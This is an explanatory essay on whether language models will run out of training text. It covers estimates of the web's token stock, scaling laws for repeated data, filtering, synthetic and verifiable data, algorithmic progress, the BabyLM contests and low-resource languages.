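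Pre-trained table models are deeper, with 12 to 24 transformer blocks, but they seem to need few of them. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced a run of consecutive blocks in eight such models with one linear map, a set of weighted sums fitted to the blocks' inputs and outputs. Replacing half of the blocks lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002, and TabPFN-3 did nearly as well with a single block left. Removing the blocks without replacing them reduced most models to chance, so the blocks do useful computation, but most of it doesn't need depth. In a smaller experiment, a six-layer model trained from scratch did as well as a 12-layer one.

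Tree methods may hold out on tables because tables have less structure for a network to reuse than photographs do. One pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture shows a bus, but a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels of the same kind, and a wheel looks much the same wherever it appears. A network therefore gains a lot from learning to detect edges once, then combining edges into wheels and wheels into vehicles. In a table, an income column alone helps predict whether a customer will repay a loan. Whoever chose the columns already did much of what a network's lower layers would do. Nothing learned about thresholds in income carries over to age, and there are few parts to combine. Telgarsky's theorem shows that boosted trees need enormous numbers of nodes to imitate certain small deep networks, but this matters little if the answers in real tables rarely depend on long chains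 of calculation.

Some tables contain rules that combine columns. In a small artificial table called monks-2, the label says whether exactly two of six attributes have their first value. No single attribute helps much in predicting the label, so the task resembles parity. Neural networks took the top three places on this table in McElfresh and colleagues' comparison. Cannistraci and Vogt also saw their largest loss on it when they kept only one block, with AUROC falling by an average of 0.128 across six models. The loss from removing blocks also tended to rise with the number of rows, though the link was weak. But networks don't always win when the rule combines columns. XGBoost came first on a table of about a million poker hands, where the label depends entirely on how the cards combine.

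## When the data run out: what large models need and how they cope

A program can generate as many artificial tables as a developer wants, but people have to write the text that language models learn from. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for pre-training grows fourfold. If both trends continue, developers will be able to train much larger models but will not have enough new text to train them on. The largest models have kept improving so far, and researchers have found several ways to get more out of the same text.

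### Why large models need so much

The first reason is that the exponents are small. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving the loss due to limited text takes about 12 times as many tokens. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the first halving would take about 17 trillion, the second 200 trillion and the third 2,400 trillion. The last figure is several times as much text as search engines index.

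A larger model also needs more text to make use of its size. Kim and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes on the same 200 million tokens, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The larger model had seven parameters for every token, so it could memorise much of the text instead of learning rules that carry over to new text.

Transformers have few built-in assumptions about their data, so they need more examples. Vision transformers overtook convolutional networks only when trained on tens of millions of images, and a language model has to learn grammar from scratch.

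### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion.

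| Source | Estimated tokens | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 trillion | No estimate |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 trillion | No estimate |

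Much of this text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without hurting their models, and that training on that portion repeatedly would make it worth up to five times its size. This gave an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years, so the median forecast for using up the stock is 2028. Epoch AI gives an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. Many developers now train small models on far more text than the usual balance of tokens and parameters calls for, which would bring the date forward by about a year.

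According to Fortune (2024), researchers first forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026, then postponed the date, partly because developers had learned to reuse text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, cite the first forecast but give an earlier date, 2024, for high-quality English text.

By late 2026, the text had probably not run out, but how much was left depended on training choices that companies keep secret. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, 10^26 operations are enough to train on about 18 trillion tokens, less than a twentieth of the effective stock. But Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from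 data* that frontier models may train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter. At 100 times, the same number of operations would be enough for about 180 trillion tokens, nearly half the stock.

Pre-training loss was also still falling. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors. Each new model also had better text and a better design, so these are not strictly learning curves and can't show how much of the gain came from additional text.

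### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Most large language models before 2023 were trained on each token only once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers to measure how much worse repeated text is than new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

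They summarised their runs in a formula. If a model reads U tokens once and then R more times, the run is worth a single pass over

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

fresh tokens. The constant R\* came out at about 15, which gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Worth this many times as much text, read once |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| No limit | 16 |

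So the first few repeats are nearly as good as new text, and after about 16 passes there is little left to gain.

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it assumes that extra passes never do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with a single pass over the same text and with equally long runs on fresh text. A token read a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, much as the formula predicts. But of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass, about a quarter ended with a higher loss than that pass.

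Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after about five passes when the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. On a fixed text, larger models did best with fewer passes, about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and about four for one with 2 billion. For a stock of half a billion tokens, the best predicted run trained a model with 164 million parameters for 5.3 passes. More computation than that made the model worse, whether it went into size or repetition.

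The order of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong replayed each portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, the loss was higher than when they spread the same repeats over the whole run.

### Larger models on a small fixed text

Chai and Xiong kept the training recipe the same throughout, but Kim and colleagues found that a different recipe removes much of the limit on size. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one because they had used the standard weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step to discourage overfitting. The standard value is 0.1, but the best value for their largest models was 3.2. With weight decay and the other settings tuned, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. A badly tuned penalty had also held back Zhu and colleagues' face detectors.

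With N in billions of parameters, the loss after tuning followed

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

A model with 300 million parameters is about 0.17 above the floor of 3.43, and one with 1.4 billion is only 0.035 above it. The floor comes from the 200 million tokens and what this training method can extract from them, not from limited capacity, since N can grow without bound.

Kim and colleagues then lowered the floor without adding text by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their scores for each possible next token. Three such models, each with 300 million parameters, did better than the fitted limit for a single model of any size. One possible reason, from Allen-Zhu and Li, is that a single network tends to learn one of several sufficient clues and ignore the others, while separately trained networks learn different ones. Averaging many small networks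 also gave the best results on the largest tables.

They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of size, repetition, weight decay and averaging. To avoid running many models at once, they also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage.

Others have gone further with similar methods. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an ensemble that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. Its models had 1.8 billion parameters each and 18 billion in total, or 180 for every token. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the input while the model learned to predict the next token. They estimate that this helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as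 much text.

All these methods need less text but more computation. At 180 parameters per token, a developer with 10 trillion tokens would need 1.8 quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as any language model discussed so far. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that the savings in text will persist with more text, but their experiments were tiny by the standards of commercial models. For now the results matter most to people with little data and small models.

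### Choosing better text

Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better model designs. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, and trained models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the improvement in text had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in computation, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent.

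The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

Villalobos and colleagues had been much less hopeful about selection. They cite one experiment in which pruning the text helped less than tripling its amount, and another in which selection helped about as much as having 20 per cent more data. The estimates differ partly because Patel and Han's 12-fold gain includes the move to much larger scrapes and measures savings in computation, not text. Filtering helps a developer who has more text than the budget can use, but not one who has already used all the good text, because it reduces the supply.

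How strictly to filter also depends on the model's size. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little spare capacity, so bad text displaces something useful, while a very large model may do best when trained on almost all the available text. A developer who filtered strictly at that scale would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, and Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the repetition would do more harm than the filtering would do good.

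Developers can also add other kinds of data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text had the same effect as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that involved only natural language. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of images and video is too small to prevent a shortage.

### Text written by models

Paying people to write more text would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Language models produce text far more cheaply. OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

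A model's output contains only what the model has learned, including its mistakes, and often less than that. Suppose a certain expression belongs in one sentence in a million, and each generation of models trains on a million sentences from the one before. Common expressions will survive, but the chance that this one never appears in a given batch is about 37 per cent, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. Researchers who repeatedly trained models on their own output found this kind of narrowing, with text that became more uniform and less realistic. Losing rare cases is a serious problem, since learning curves keep falling largely because learners go on meeting them.

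Banko and Brill saw an early version of this problem in 2001, when accuracy rose and then fell as they added text that their own classifiers had labelled. Mixing human and generated text reduces the damage, as does making the generated text more varied. AI companies use synthetic text widely, according to Patel and Han, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can extend a collection of human text. They consider this question crucial because curation alone can get only so much out of a fixed stock of text.

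### Answers that can be checked

Generated data work much better when something outside the model can check whether they are correct. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem one time in ten. If it tries a problem 50 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is over 99 per cent. A program that checks answers can pick out the successes, and training on them makes success more likely next time. The checker adds information the model did not have about which attempts were correct, so the model is not simply trained on its own mistakes.

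The first great success in generating training data came in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, where the winner is determined by the rules. AlphaGeometry learned to prove geometry theorems from artificial problems alone. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming now applies the same idea to language models after pre-training. The simulated robots that Wang and colleagues trained also produced their own data, and there too they improved only if the data were good enough.

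This second stage now accounts for a large part of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open models whose underlying pre-trained models had the same perplexity, so that pre-training could not explain the differences between them. It estimates that their scores on a combined index of capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 per cent range 35 to 75). By this estimate, roughly half of recent progress in open models came from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading closed models.

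The supply of such data is limited too, because someone has to write the tasks and build the checkers, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for a legal opinion or a short story. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues doubted that success in mathematics and games would extend to language in general, where nobody can check an answer automatically. Training on a model's attempts also requires that some of them succeed, and the model usually gains that ability from pre-training on human text.

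### Scale or method?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki expresses the common view that AI developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. If so, a shortage of text should eventually slow AI progress, unless better methods can make up for it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and the predicted score is

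score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent, and α sets how sharply the score rises on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets half marks. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that after a year developers need only a sixth of the computation to reach the same capability. An earlier estimate, which Villalobos and colleagues quote, was about 2.5-fold.

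If pre-training computation grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective computation grows 24-fold, and better methods account for about 56 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. With the earlier estimate, their share is about 40 per cent. Whether methods now contribute more than scale therefore depends on which estimate is right, and the older one has an uncertainty range of about 1.3-fold to 6-fold.

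Kaplan, of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and some of the 2026 Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's figures are better evidence than outside estimates, which had overstated the computation behind Claude models, but they come from a single company. Kaplan also calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, presumably because finding better methods takes many experiments.

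The two are also hard to separate. Epoch AI counts filtering the training text as software progress, so these estimates include some gains from better data. Many methods also matter because they make scale usable. Residual connections did little for an 18-layer image network but let researchers train much deeper ones. Patel and Han think most of the value of better model designs since 2019 has come from making scale usable, which a comparison at a small, fixed budget misses. Their 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year, far below Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold a year. The difference may come from reinforcement learning, unpublished methods or gains that appear only in large runs.

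### How little a child hears

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a child learns to speak from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words, some 11,000 times that 100 million. A human brain, at least, can learn language from far fewer words than these models use.

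BabyLM is a contest to train language models on limited data. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) invited researchers to train on a fixed collection of either 10 million or 100 million words, based on the kind of language children encounter. A third track limited only the amount of text, so entrants could choose their sources and include data other than text. The organisers gave every model the same tests of grammar and understanding.

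The first contest drew more than 30 entries. The winners used a modified transformer and, on some tests, beat models trained on trillions of words. Other teams did well by training on shorter passages, or by training one model to imitate another. Many entrants started with simple language and moved on to harder material, which seems the most natural approach for a child, but this mostly failed to help. In the second contest, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), entries that trained with more computation tended to do better, and none that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baselines.

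These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that computation can partly replace text. They do not close the gap, because the contests mostly test grammar and simple understanding, and a model trained on 100 million words has read far too little to know much about chemistry or history. A child doesn't know much about those subjects either, and a large model learns facts from much of its text, so comparing the two overstates how inefficiently the model learns language itself.

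The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Children see, touch and act on the things people talk about, and adults answer them. They are also born with brains shaped by evolution, which gives them a stronger inductive bias than a transformer has. The failure of the image entries counts a little against the first explanation, though captioned pictures reproduce little of a child's experience.

### Fields with little data

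Data have long been scarce for most languages and many specialised subjects. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 100 million tokens for one of their experiments because that is about how much text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian remains after a standard web collection is filtered. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical data, mathematical text and high-quality code as scarce.

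A university can afford the computation needed to train a model for such a language. A single pass over 100 million tokens calls for a model of only about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got the best results by enlarging the model and repeating the text, which took around 7,000 times as much computation and cut the loss by more than half. That still comes to only about 3 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of a 10^26-operation run.

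When data are scarce, starting with a model trained on plentiful data from another field usually works better than training from scratch, as it did for photographs and tables. Kim and colleagues did this for mathematics. They continued training existing models on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with repetition and averaging, and got better results than the standard method did with all 73 billion. This approach does depend on the original model's developers and the languages and subjects they chose to include.

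Very few organisations can train the original models. Warstadt and colleagues give this as one reason for starting the contest, since researchers who cannot train a model cannot easily study how it learns. Newcomers can at least download public text from Common Crawl, but they cannot get private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, about twice the indexed web. Using this text would violate its writers' privacy, and much of it is probably of poor quality. It is also split between competing companies, so one developer is unlikely to train on all of it. Even doing so would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.
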